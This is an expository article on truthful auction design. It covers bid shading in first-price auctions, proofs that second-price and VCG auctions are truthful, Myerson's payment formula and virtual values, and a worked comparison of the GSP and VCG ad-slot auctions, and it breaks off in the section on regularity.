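# Truthful Bidding in Auctions: When Reported Valuations Can Be Taken at Face Value

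## Valuations, bids and the step that treats one as the other

In an auction, buyers submit bids, and a rule fixed in advance determines the winner and the price. Dutch growers sell flowers this way, governments sell bonds and radio frequencies, and search engines sell advertising space. Sellers usually hold auctions because they do not know what the item is worth to each buyer. Each buyer knows, at least roughly, but her bid may affect what she pays, so she may have reason to bid less than the item is worth to her. Under some rules, a buyer can do no better than bid exactly what the item is worth to her, so the seller can take her bid at face value.

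### What the designer wants and what the designer sees

Suppose a seller has one painting and three people want it. Ana would pay at most $100, Ben $80 and Cleo $50. These amounts are their valuations. The designer, who writes the rules of the auction, may want to maximize welfare, the sum of the winners' valuations for what they receive, which here means selling to Ana. Or the designer may want to maximize revenue, which also depends on the valuations because nobody will knowingly pay more than their own. But the designer sees only the three bids, which may differ from the valuations.

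*Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson 1981), which solved the revenue problem for a single item, starts from this ignorance, which can have two sources. Others may not know how much Ana enjoys looking at the painting, or they may not know something she knows about the painting itself, such as whether it is an old master or a copy. If the bidders care only about enjoyment, hearing Ben's valuation gives Ana no reason to change her own, and economists say the bidders have private values. If Ana is unsure whether the painting is authentic, a low valuation from a well-informed Ben gives her reason to lower hers.

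The private-values case is easier to analyse but less common. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, gives the example of companies bidding for an oil lease. Each pays for its own geological test, and each would revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results. According to the Academy, most real auctions mix private and shared elements, and resale alone is enough to break the assumption that one bidder's valuation carries no information about another's.

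A second assumption is that bidders have quasi-linear utility. Each bidder gains the value of what she receives minus the price she pays, and has no budget limit or other payment constraint. If Ana values the painting at $100 and wins it at $70, she gains $30, and if she loses and pays nothing, she gains $0.

An auction then consists of two functions of the bids. The allocation rule fixes who gets what, and the payment rule fixes who pays what. Write v for a bidder's valuation, b for her bid, and r for the list of everyone else's bids. Let x(b, r) be her chance of winning and p(b, r) her payment. Her gain is v·x(b, r) − p(b, r), and the auction is truthful if

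v·x(v, r) − p(v, r) ≥ v·x(b, r) − p(b, r)

for every valuation v, every alternative bid b and every r. In words, bidding her valuation is a best choice whatever the others bid. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, uses the common synonym strategy-proof.

Myerson used a weaker condition, Bayesian incentive compatibility. An auction satisfies it if each bidder maximizes her expected payoff by bidding her valuation, given the probability distribution of the others' valuations and assuming that they also bid truthfully. He also required individual rationality, which means that no bidder expects to be worse off by taking part than by staying out.

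### The first-price auction: bids at half the valuation

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. If Ana bids her valuation of 100, she may well win, but she gains nothing. To gain, she has to bid below her valuation, which is called bid shading, and the right amount of shading depends on what she expects the others to bid.

The economist William Vickrey, of Columbia University, worked out the simplest case in 1961. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* he supposed that each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Take two such bidders, and suppose that the second always bids half her valuation. Her bid is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and ½, so a bid of b by the first bidder beats it with probability 2b, as long as b is at most ½. (Bidding more than ½ is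 pointless, since ½ already wins for sure.) The first bidder's expected gain is

(v − b) · 2b = 2vb − 2b².

The slope of this expression in b is 2v − 4b, which is zero at b = v/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham show the same result in their lecture slides, *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*. A bidder with a valuation of 0.8 who bids 0.4 wins with probability 0.8 and gains 0.4 when she wins, for an average gain of 0.32. Bidding 0.3 or 0.5 lowers the average to 0.30, and bidding the full 0.8 lowers it to zero.

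If one bidder bids half her valuation, the other does best by bidding half of hers, so both bidding half is an equilibrium. Vickrey showed that with N bidders, each bids (N − 1)/N of her valuation, so ten bidders would each bid 90% of theirs. Adding bidders narrows the gap between bid and valuation but never closes it.

In this symmetric case, the bidder with the highest valuation makes the highest bid. Vickrey saw that this can fail when the bidders differ. Jin and Lu (2022) give an example in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*. One bidder always has a valuation of 1, and the other's is uniform between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium they describe, the first bidder has to randomise, because the second could narrowly outbid a predictable bid. When the second bidder's valuation is ¾, she bids ⅔ and wins about 55% of the time, although the item is worth more to her rival. Jin and Lu also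 proved that in any equilibrium of a first-price auction with independent valuations, average welfare is at least 1 − 1/e² of the best possible, or about 86.5%, and that this bound is tight. A loss of up to 13.5% may be tolerable in some sales, but a designer who equates the highest bid with the highest valuation will not notice it.

Myerson's revelation principle offers a way round shading, in theory. A designer who can work out how bidders will shade can ask for their valuations and do the shading for them. With two bidders whose valuations are uniform on [0, 1], the designer gives the item to the higher reporter and charges her half her report. A bidder with valuation v who reports s beats a truthful rival with probability s and gains v − s/2 when she wins. Her average gain, s·(v − s/2), is greatest at s = v, so honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the outcome is the same as in the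 first-price auction. Myerson showed that the same construction works for any equilibrium of any auction in his setting, so a designer can consider only auctions in which honesty is an equilibrium without ruling out any equilibrium outcome.

The principle has exceptions. *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (2026) constructs one in which a bidder's valuation limits the bids she can make. A single buyer's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1, and only buyers with valuations below ⅔ can bid above 1. The seller charges ⅓ for bids above 1 and ⅔ for other positive bids. Buyers between ⅓ and ⅔ then pay ⅓ and buyers above ⅔ pay ⅔, so the seller's average revenue is ⅓, compared with ¼ from the best truthful auction. The example is contrived, but it shows that the principle depends on the assumption, usually unmentioned, that any bidder can imitate any other.

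The halving auction is Bayesian incentive compatible but not truthful in the strong sense. If a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 learns that her rival has reported 0.2, she should report 0.21 and pay about 0.1. Honest reporting was best only on average, and only because the designer had the odds right. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, connects this to the economist Robert Wilson's criticism that a mechanism should not rely on details that everyone knows in the model but not in reality. With private values, requiring honest reporting to be optimal whatever the bidders believe about one another is equivalent to requiring strong truthfulness. The survey also reports a result by Chung and Ely about a seller who knows the odds of the valuations but not the bidders' beliefs, and who judges each auction by its revenue under the worst beliefs they could hold. Under a regularity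 condition, such a seller can get no more revenue than the best strongly truthful auction yields.

### The second-price auction: why the valuation is the best bid

Vickrey's proposal was to keep the sealed bids and the highest-bidder-wins rule and change only the price. The winner pays the second-highest bid.

Ben values the painting at $80. He could bid $80, underbid at $60 or overbid at $100, and his gain from each bid depends on his rivals' highest bid.

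| Highest rival bid | Ben bids $60 | Ben bids $80 | Ben bids $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | wins, gains 30 | wins, gains 30 | wins, gains 30 |
| $70 | loses, gains 0 | wins, gains 10 | wins, gains 10 |
| $90 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, gains −10 |
| $110 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 |

The general proof follows the same cases. Let m be the highest rival bid. If Ben wins, he pays m whatever his own bid was, so he gains v − m when he wins and 0 when he loses. Suppose he overbids, so that b > v. If m is below v, the overbid and the honest bid both win at the same price, and if m is above b, both lose. If m lies between v and b, only the overbid wins, and Ben loses m − v because he pays more than his valuation. Now suppose he underbids, so that b < v. If m is below b, both bids win at the same price, and if m is above v, both lose. If m lies between b and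 v, only the honest bid wins, so by underbidding he misses a gain of v − m. The result also holds for ties, since at m = v he gains 0 either way, and at m = b a tied bid does no better than the honest one. So no bid ever does better than bidding his valuation, and the proof requires no probabilities or guesses about the rivals.

It did use private values, since v stayed put whatever the rivals' bids might have revealed, and it used quasi-linear utility. It also used the fact that Ben's price is his threshold price, the lowest bid with which he would still have won. A price that merely ignores the winner's own bid is not enough. Vickrey considered charging the third-highest bid and found that bidders would then bid above their valuations. With Ana at 100 and Cleo at 50, an honest Ben loses, but a bid of 110 would win him the painting for 50. (The general conditions for truthfulness build on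 this idea of a threshold.)

Vickrey was the first economist to set this out, but the format was older. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, traced it to stamp dealers. In 1893 Wainwright & Lewis, of Northampton, Massachusetts, announced a sealed-bid sale in which each lot would go for between 1 and 10 cents above the second-highest bid. Four years later the New York dealer William P. Brown told customers that if the top two bids on a lot were $10 and $2, the $10 bidder would get it for $2.10. The dealers wanted postal bidders to pay what they would have paid in the room, where bidding stops soon after the second-most-eager buyer drops out. By one collector's estimate, at least several hundred stamp companies had run such sales before Vickrey's article.

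### Leaving strategy out of the model

The designer with the painting wanted to choose the allocation that maximises the sum of valuations, v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + v₃x₃, where x is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else. A designer who ignores strategy maximises b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ instead, replacing the valuations with bids without modelling how the bidders chose them. A designer maximising revenue makes the same replacement in a more complicated formula. In a truthful auction, the two sums are equal if the bidders understand their own interest. Ausubel and Milgrom stress in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that this holds even though the bidders know the seller will use their reports to allocate the goods.

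Truthfulness saves the designer a lot of work. Without it, a designer looking for the best auction rule must predict the bids under every candidate rule before computing welfare or revenue. Predicting the bids requires estimating what each bidder believes about the others and then solving for the equilibrium. Vickrey wrote that this involved "extremely difficult mathematics" in all but the simplest cases. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms for the first-price auction, and they cover only bidders whose valuations are drawn independently from one shared distribution. Earlier papers had proved the computation hard when bidders disagree about the distributions or when their valuations are correlated in arbitrary ways.

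Truthful bidding also saves bidders effort. Vickrey observed that a bidder in a second-price auction need only appraise the item for herself, whereas in a first-price auction she must study the whole market. *Package Bids in Combinatorial Electricity Auctions* (2025) extends the point to a bidder who chooses which bundles to bid on and at what prices, while anticipating which bundle the auction will award. Once truthful prices are known to be optimal, she no longer has to choose prices, and the two-level problem reduces to a single level with no loss of expected profit.

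Researchers also infer valuations from bids. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) proves that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the auction it studies, then uses advertisers' bids to infer what they would pay for a conversion, such as a purchase that follows an ad. The proof covers advertisers who treat each auction separately. It doesn't hold if they look ahead, because a bid today can influence an ad's quality score, which multiplies the bid, and so change later auctions.

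Treating bids as valuations without justification can cause gross errors. Suppose the designer gave the painting, free, to whoever reported the highest valuation. Everyone would name an enormous figure, so the allocation would look optimal on the reports, but the reports would be worthless. Real bidding data can lead to subtler errors. In the first-price auction with two uniform bidders, the seller earns ⅓ on average. A seller who treated the recorded bids as valuations would average the lower bid from each auction and forecast that a second-price auction would earn ⅙, half as much. But bidders would stop shading their bids after the switch, so the price would be the lower valuation, which still averages ⅓. Sellers can also be mistaken about which kind of auction they run. According to Li, Google wrongly claimed that its early advertising auction was strategy-proof, apparently in good faith.

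For a rule as simple as the second-price auction, a proof shows how a bidder should bid. Other rules are too complicated for such a proof, so researchers use computational tests that search for cases where a bidder would gain by lying about their valuation. Controlled experiments can measure whether people actually bid as they should, because the experimenter assigns the valuations. In laboratory second-price auctions, people often overbid. Advertising markets provide field data on bids and revenue, and case records of past auctions provide evidence on whether sellers follow the announced rule, as the mathematics assumes.

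## Proofs: which auction rules make truthful bidding the best choice

In the second-price auction, Ben's bid decides whether he gets the painting, but the price he would pay depends only on his rivals' bids. Every truthful auction has this feature, but so does the third-price auction, where bidders do best to overbid. A complete test therefore needs a second condition.

### The menu test

Hold the rivals' bids fixed and consider what one bidder can achieve by changing hers. Some outcomes are within her reach, such as winning the painting or leaving with nothing. An auction is truthful exactly when two conditions hold for every bidder and every set of rival bids:

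1. Each outcome she can reach has a single price, whichever bid she uses to reach it.
2. Among those outcomes, the auction gives her the one with the largest gain at those prices, taking her bid as her valuation.

Nisan (2007), in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, proves this in a few lines. If the first condition fails, two bids lead to the same outcome at different prices, and a bidder whose valuation matches the higher-priced bid does better by submitting the other. If the second fails, then for some valuation another reachable outcome gives a larger gain, and a bidder with that valuation does better by submitting a bid that leads to it. If both hold, a false bid can only move her to another outcome at its listed price, and her honest bid already gets her the outcome with the largest gain.

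A truthful auction in effect offers each bidder her own list of prices, determined by her rivals' bids, and chooses the option that is best for her at those prices according to her reported valuation. Because she cannot change the prices, she gains nothing by misreporting.

The first-price auction fails the first condition, because a bidder who wins with 90 could often have won with 85 and paid less. The third-price auction fails the second, because Ben would have bought the painting at Cleo's $50 but could not get it with an honest bid.

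### Bidders described by a single number

In many auctions one number describes a bidder completely, such as dollars per painting or dollars per click. Let x(b) be the amount she receives when she bids b, with the rivals' bids held fixed. It may be a chance of winning or a number of clicks. Her gain is v·x(b) − p(b). For such bidders there is an exact description of all truthful auctions, which usually carries Myerson's name. Suppose that a bid of zero costs nothing. Then the auction is truthful if and only if

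- x(b) never falls as b rises, and
- p(v) = v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt.

To see why the allocation cannot fall, take two valuations v < w. In a truthful auction a bidder with valuation v does not gain by bidding w, and a bidder with valuation w does not gain by bidding v. Written out and rearranged, the two statements give

v·[x(w) − x(v)] ≤ p(w) − p(v) ≤ w·[x(w) − x(v)].

Since the left end is no larger than the right end, (w − v)·[x(w) − x(v)] is at least zero, and so x(w) ≥ x(v).

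The same inequality also shows that, for a given allocation rule, at most one payment rule with p(0) = 0 can make the auction truthful. If we divide the interval from 0 to v into n equal steps, apply the inequality to each step and add the results, we get a lower and an upper bound on p(v). These bounds differ by (v/n)·[x(v) − x(0)], which goes to zero as n grows, so only one value of p(v) is possible.

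Under this formula, bidding truthfully gains a bidder at least as much as any other bid. A bidder with valuation v who bids b gains v·x(b) − p(b), which the formula turns into (v − b)·x(b) + ∫₀ᵇ x(t) dt. Bidding v gains ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt. If b is below v, the truthful gain minus the gain from bidding b is the area under x between b and v, minus (v − b)·x(b). This difference is never negative, because x is at least x(b) between b and v. If b is above v, the difference is (b − v)·x(b) minus the area under x between v and b, which is never negative because x is at most x(b) there.

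Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) illustrates the formula with a plot of x against the bid. In the rectangle with width v and height x(v), the area under the curve is the bidder's gain and the rest is her payment.

Textbooks usually derive the payment with calculus. They divide the double inequality by w − v, let w approach v to get p′(v) = v·x′(v), and integrate. *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited* (Apt and Heering, 2022) points out that this fails for step-shaped allocations such as the second-price auction's. There x jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid m and is flat everywhere else, so x′ is zero wherever it exists, and integrating v·x′(v) gives a price of zero instead of m. Nisan's chapter has this gap, and the Brown notes still integrate the same way. The usual proof is flawed, but the paper proves that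 the payment formula itself holds for every allocation that never falls.

#### Threshold prices

When a bidder either wins or loses, x jumps from 0 to 1 at some bid c, and the formula gives a winner's payment as v − (v − c) = c, her threshold price. Losers pay nothing. To make such a rule truthful, a designer need only check that raising a winning bid never makes it lose, and then charge each winner the bid below which she would have lost.

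Suppose the seller has two identical prints, and Ana, Ben and Cleo want one print each and value it at $100, $80 and $50. Ana and Ben win, and either would have won with any bid above $50, so both should pay $50. If each winner instead paid the next bid down, Ana would pay $80 and Ben $50. Ana could then bid $60, still win a print and pay only $50.

A truthful auction need not sell to the highest bidder. If the seller multiplies Ben's bid by 1.5 before comparing it with the others, his $80 counts as $120 and beats Ana's $100. The auction is truthful if Ben pays his threshold, 100/1.5 or about $66.67, although welfare would be higher if Ana won.

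For some rules about who wins, no price can make truthful bidding the best choice. Suppose the painting goes to the second-highest bidder and the other two bids are $100 and $50. Ben wins with any bid between those amounts and loses with any bid above $100. If he values the painting at $80 and wins by bidding truthfully, the price must be at most $80, or he would rather lose. But if he valued it at $120, a truthful bid would lose, while a bid of $80 would win him the painting at that same price.

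The theorem also covers lotteries. Suppose Ben is the only bidder, and the seller gives him the painting with a percentage chance equal to his bid, so a bid of $80 wins 80% of the time. Under the formula, he pays v²/200 on average for a bid of v. If he bids his valuation of $80, he receives $64 of value on average and pays $32, for an average gain of $32. Bidding $60 or $100 would lower his average gain to $30.

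The seller could charge Ben the $32 whether or not he wins, but bidding honestly would then be best only on average over the lottery. Alternatively, the seller could draw a price at random between $0 and $100 and sell to Ben at that price if his bid covers it. He would still win 80% of the time and pay $32 on average, but bidding honestly would be best whatever price comes up. Nisan calls this second property truthfulness in the universal sense. The distinction matters if bidders dislike risk or can find out the result of the draw.

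A parallel theorem describes Bayesian incentive compatible auctions, with x and p averaged over the rivals' valuations. Take two bidders whose valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, and any auction that gives the item to the higher valuation and charges losers nothing. A bidder with valuation v wins with probability v, so her average payment must be v² − v²/2 = v²/2. In the first-price auction she pays v/2 with probability v. In the second-price auction she wins with probability v and then pays the rival's valuation, which averages v/2. The two payments agree. Since v²/2 averages ⅙ for each bidder, the two together pay the ⅓ that each auction earns. (Myerson's virtual values, which a revenue-maximising seller adds up instead of valuations, come from the same averaging.)

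### Many goods: the VCG auction

A single number is too little when the seller offers several different items and bidders care which ones they get. Suppose each bidder reports a valuation for every outcome, where an outcome is a complete assignment of the items. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG auction, named after Vickrey and the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, works in two steps:

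1. It chooses the outcome a with the largest sum of reported valuations.
2. It charges each bidder the best total that the others could have reached without her, minus the total that they reach under a.

The difference in the second step is the loss that Ana's presence causes the others. With one painting on sale, Ben loses $80 and Cleo loses nothing, so Ana pays $80, as in the second-price auction.

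The proof that VCG is truthful is short. Let O(a) be the others' reported total under outcome a, and H the best total they could have reached without her. Her gain is

v(a) − [H − O(a)] = v(a) + O(a) − H.

Her report cannot change H, so she wants the outcome with the largest v(a) + O(a). If she reports v honestly, the auction chooses an outcome that maximises this sum, so lying cannot give her a better result.

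*VCG Mechanisms* (Kesselheim, 2020) gives an example with two items and two bidders, here called Dora and Emil. Dora would pay up to $5 for item A or $9 for item B, but wants only one of them. Emil would pay up to $5 for B and nothing for A. Giving Dora B is worth $9, while giving her A and Emil B is worth $10, so the auction gives A to Dora and B to Emil. Dora pays nothing, because Emil would get B even without her. Emil pays $4, because without him Dora would get B, which is worth $9 to her, instead of A, which is worth $5.

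Dora values B more than A, so she might consider exaggerating her valuation of B. If she reported $20 for it, she would get B and pay the $5 that Emil loses, for a gain of $4. Her honest report gets her A for $0, a gain of $5. At these prices, the auction has already picked the item that gains her more.

If bids are honest and no valuation is negative, nobody loses by taking part. A bidder's gain equals the best total with her minus the best total without her, and adding a bidder cannot lower the best total. Truthful bidding remains the best choice if the designer replaces H with any other amount that depends only on the other bidders' reports, because the proof used no other property of H. These rules are called Groves mechanisms. Sellers rarely use the VCG auction, partly because it can yield little revenue and bidders can manipulate it by coordinating their reports.

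#### Why approximate winners spoil the proof

The proof requires the designer to maximise the same sum as the bidder. With many items, the best outcome can be very hard to compute, so a designer may settle for a good one. Kesselheim considers a natural shortcut, the greedy rule, which goes through the bids from highest to lowest and accepts each one if both the item and the bidder are still free. This rule always reaches at least half of the best possible total, but Kesselheim shows that no payments can make it truthful.

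The proof needs only two items and two bidders. Emil now bids $100 for A and nothing for B, and Dora, who wants one item, has one of two valuations.

| Dora's valuation for A | Dora's valuation for B | Greedy gives Dora |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | $10 | B |
| $120 | $110 | A |

Under the menu test, each item must have a fixed price on Dora's list. In the first row, she must be willing to take B although A is worth $80 more to her, so A must cost at least $80 more than B. In the second row, she must be willing to take A, which is worth $10 more to her than B, so A can cost at most $10 more. No pair of prices meets both conditions.

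Greedy has given Dora A when she cares less about the difference between the items and B when she cares more. This violates a condition that Nisan calls weak monotonicity, the counterpart for many goods of an allocation that never falls as the bid rises. If a change in one bidder's report moves the outcome from b to a, the change must not have lowered her reported valuation of a relative to b. Every truthful auction satisfies this condition. When the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two possible valuations is also possible, the condition also guarantees that there are payments that make the auction truthful.

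### Ad slots: VCG and GSP side by side

Search engines sell a ranked list of advertising slots, and higher slots attract more clicks. In the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the second-highest gets the next one, and so on, and each pays the next-highest bid for every click. With a single slot, this is the second-price auction.

Take three slots whose ads receive 0.2, 0.18 and 0.1 clicks per search, and four advertisers who value a click at $10, $4, $2 and $1. Suppose that the other three bid honestly. The top advertiser then faces these choices, with payments and gains in dollars per search:

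| Her bid | Slot | Clicks | GSP payment | GSP gain | VCG payment | VCG gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above $4 (such as an honest $10) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| $2 to $4 (such as $3) | 2 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| $1 to $2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Under GSP she gains more by bidding $3 than by telling the truth. Under VCG the truth is best.

Her VCG payment of $0.34 is the total loss her presence causes the other advertisers. Without her, the $4 advertiser would move up and get 0.02 more clicks, worth $0.08. The $2 advertiser would get 0.08 more, worth $0.16, and the $1 advertiser would get 0.1 clicks instead of none, worth $0.10.

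Myerson's formula gives the same figure. As her bid rises past $1, $2 and $4, her clicks increase by 0.1, 0.08 and 0.02. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn show that when clicks rise in steps like this, the payment is the sum of each threshold times its increase, here 0.10 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.34.

GSP passes the first half of the menu test, since her own bid does not change the price of a given slot. It fails the second half because it charges too much for moving from the second slot to the first. The move brings 0.02 more clicks and costs 0.80 − 0.36 = $0.44 more, or $22 for each extra click. Only an advertiser who values a click above $22 would want to move up, yet GSP gives the first slot to anyone who bids more than $4. Under VCG the extra clicks cost $4 each.

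Whether shading is profitable depends on the page layout. If the second slot received 0.12 clicks instead of 0.18, the $3 bid would gain only 0.96 under GSP, and bidding her true value would be the best of her options. Varian and Harris, both of Google, made this a main argument for VCG in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (2014). An advertiser's best GSP bid depends on how clicks fall off from slot to slot, which may change when the search engine switches between showing ads in a column and in a row. Her best VCG bid is her value per click, which stays roughly the same when the layout changes.

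They also describe the prices at which a GSP auction can settle, where no advertiser would rather have another slot at that slot's price. With the four advertisers above, the lowest such prices are $1.70, $1.44 and $1 per click, and the highest are $3.60, $2.89 and $2. Each price is the next advertiser's bid, so the advertiser who values a click at $4 may bid anything from $1.70 to $3.60, depending on which equilibrium the market has reached. The seller's revenue ranges from $0.70 per search to about twice that. At the lowest prices every advertiser pays what VCG would charge, and Varian and Harris show that this holds in general.

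A seller can collect VCG payments one click at a time, without good estimates of the click rates. Each click on the first slot costs the top advertiser the second-highest bid, here $4. Each click on the second slot earns her a credit of $4 − $2 = $2, and each click on the third a credit of $2 − $1 = $1. Over 1,000 searches, she owes $800 and gets back $360 and $100, so she pays $340, or $0.34 per search.

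### How much freedom the designer has

VCG is one way to make the welfare-maximising allocation truthful. Whether there are others depends on which valuations the bidders might have.

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) shows that, in its setting, only Groves mechanisms make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and produce efficient decisions. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmstrom, 1979) extends the result to any smoothly connected set of valuations, including every convex set. It also gives an example of a set that is not smoothly connected, where other efficient and truthful rules may exist.

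This follows from the same argument that determined the payment for one-number bidders. Nisan takes two nearly identical valuations, v and w, that lead to different outcomes a and b. A bidder with either valuation must not gain by reporting the other, so the price of b minus the price of a lies between v(b) − v(a) and w(b) − w(a). As v and w approach each other, these bounds meet, and the allocation rule alone determines the difference in price. If the possible valuations form a single connected set, a chain of such comparisons links all the outcomes. The prices are then fixed except for a lump sum that depends on the other bidders' reports.

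A truthful rule that always makes the efficient decision may not collect enough to cover a project's cost. Suppose a bridge costs $100 and two citizens value it at $60 and $50. Building it is efficient. VCG charges the first citizen 100 − 50 = $50 and the second 100 − 60 = $40, so the payments fall $10 short of the cost. By uniqueness, no other truthful rule that always makes the efficient decision can collect more, as long as it never charges people who place no value on the bridge.

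When the set of possible valuations has gaps, an efficient auction can use prices outside the Groves family and still make truthful bidding the best choice. Suppose everyone knows that Ana values the painting at either $40 or $100, and Ben has bid $80. An efficient auction gives Ana the painting only if her valuation is $100, and any price between $40 and $100 makes truthful bidding her best choice. VCG would charge her $80, but the seller could charge $100 without changing who gets the painting. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) derives the efficient auction with the highest revenue for general sets of valuations, including disconnected ones. Its prices depend on the chosen allocation in ways that the Groves family does not allow.

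Real auctions have gaps between possible bids because bids come in whole cents. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2024), in *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design*, work with finite lists of possible valuations. When each bidder is described by one number, an auction on such a list is truthful if no bidder gains by misreporting their valuation by one step in either direction, so there is no need to check larger lies. With one-cent steps, a winner's price can vary by at most a cent, so the gaps hardly matter.

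A designer who does not insist on maximising welfare can use other truthful rules, but a 1979 theorem by Kevin Roberts limits which ones. If there are at least three possible outcomes and bidders may place any value on each, every implementable rule must be a weighted version of VCG (Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan, *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*). The designer may give each bidder a weight, add a fixed bonus to some outcomes and exclude others in advance, but must then choose the outcome with the largest weighted sum. Multiplying Ben's bid by 1.5 is a rule of this kind. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers rules without payments. If voters may rank three or more outcomes in any order, the only truthful rules under which each outcome can win are those in which one voter decides.

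Roberts's assumption that any valuation is possible rarely holds in an auction. It allows Ana to care whether Ben or Cleo gets the other print, and to prefer nothing to two prints. Bidders usually care only about what they receive themselves, and they seldom prefer fewer goods to more. Dobzinski and Nisan, in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*, gave a new proof, hoping it would help extend the theorem to auctions of several goods.

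When each bidder is described by one number, many rules outside Roberts's list are truthful. Suppose Ana would pay $100 for a pair of prints and has no use for just one, while Ben would pay $80 for the first and Cleo $50 for the second. Maximising welfare gives the prints to Ben and Cleo, who together value them at $130. A designer could instead maximise the sum of squared valuations. Ana's square is 10,000 and the other two add up to 8,900, so she wins. Raising her bid can never make her lose, so the rule is truthful if she pays her threshold, the square root of 8,900, or about $94.34.

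### What the revelation principle allows

By the revelation principle, auctions that do not ask for valuations offer a designer no further possibilities. The general proof uses the same method as the halving auction, in which the auctioneer shaded the bids on the bidders' behalf.

Suppose every bidder in some auction, however complicated, has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, and call it s(v) for a bidder with valuation v. We can then define a new auction in which each bidder reports a valuation and the auctioneer plays the corresponding strategy in the old auction for her. She receives and pays whatever results. If a bidder with valuation v gained by reporting w, then s(w) would have beaten s(v) in the old auction, which contradicts the assumption that s(v) was best. So honest reporting is a best choice in the new auction, and with honest reports the two auctions have the same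 winners and payments.

In an auction with a steadily rising price and private values, each bidder does best to stay in until the price reaches her valuation. The construction turns this into a new auction in which she writes down a valuation and the auctioneer drops out for her when the price reaches it. Cleo's proxy leaves at $50 and Ben's at $80, so Ana buys the painting for $80. This new auction is the second-price auction.

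A designer choosing a rule can therefore consider only truthful auctions. If none of them achieves some combination of allocation and payments, then no auction in which bidders have dominant strategies achieves it either. The designer may still miss practical advantages. Nisan notes that an auction with several rounds can require much less communication than one in which bidders report every valuation at the start. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of the new auction, which may have others with different results.

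The revelation principle doesn't justify reading the bids in an existing auction as valuations. Each bid is s(v), the bidder's strategy s applied to the valuation v, so recovering v requires knowing s. In the GSP example, a search engine could ask the advertisers for their valuations, compute the lowest equilibrium bids and enter those on their behalf. It would then be running a VCG auction. But the bids in the GSP records would still be $1.70 for the advertiser who values a click at $4 and $1.44 for the one who values it at $2.

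Google ran into this problem when ads sold on other websites could also compete in ad exchanges, many of which used the second-price auction. An advertiser who valued a click at $4 but carried over her GSP bid of $1.70 would lose there to a rival who valued the click at $2. According to Varian and Harris, switching these ads from GSP to a version of VCG in late 2012 removed the inconsistency, because advertisers' bids then matched their valuations in both auctions.

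## Proofs: optimising welfare or revenue on truthful reports

When bids equal valuations, the designer can choose the allocation by ordinary optimisation. If each bidder is described by a single number, the designer can choose the allocation rule without considering payments, because the rule determines them.

Welfare is the simpler objective because maximising it doesn't require knowing how likely different valuations are. With ranked ad slots, welfare is clicks times value per click, summed over the advertisers, and ranking the advertisers by bid maximises it.

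### Revenue as a sum of virtual values

Revenue looks harder, because it consists of payments rather than valuations. Myerson turned it into a sum of the same form as welfare. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's valuation is at most v, and let f(v) be the density, the rate at which F rises at v. Hold the rivals' bids fixed. A truthful bidder with valuation v pays v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt, so her average payment over all her possible valuations is

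∫ [v·x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(t) dt]·f(v) dv.

Each x(t) in the inner integral lowers the payment at every valuation above t, and those valuations have total probability 1 − F(t). Collecting everything that multiplies x(v) gives

∫ x(v)·[v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)]·f(v) dv.

The expression in square brackets is the virtual value, φ(v). Summing over the bidders shows that expected revenue equals the expected sum of the winners' virtual values. Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) proves this for truthful auctions in which one number describes each bidder and nobody loses by taking part.

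A seller who posts a price v to one buyer makes a sale with probability 1 − F(v). If she cuts the price by a small amount ε, the probability of a sale rises by about εf(v), and each added sale brings in about v. She also loses ε whenever the buyer would have paid the old price, which is an expected loss of ε(1 − F(v)). Dividing her net gain by the added probability of a sale gives the virtual value, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). The virtual value is therefore what she earns by serving a buyer with valuation v, minus the discount this forces her to give to buyers with higher valuations.

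Suppose the seller of the painting thinks each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Then φ(v) = 2v − 100, so Ana's $100 has a virtual value of 100, Ben's $80 has 60 and Cleo's $50 has 0. A bidder with a valuation of $30 would have −40, and selling to her would cost more in discounts than it brought in. The seller should pick the highest virtual value and keep the painting if all are negative. Since φ rises with v and is the same for everyone, the winner is the highest bidder, provided she bids at least $50. Her threshold price is the second-highest bid or $50, whichever is larger, so Myerson's optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of $50. With only one bidder, a seller who always sold would earn nothing, since any bid would win, while a price of $50 earns $25 on average.

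#### Regularity and ironing

If φ never falls as the valuation rises, raising a bid can't turn a winner into a loser, so charging the winner the threshold price makes the auction truthful. Myerson calls the problem regular when φ is strictly increasing.

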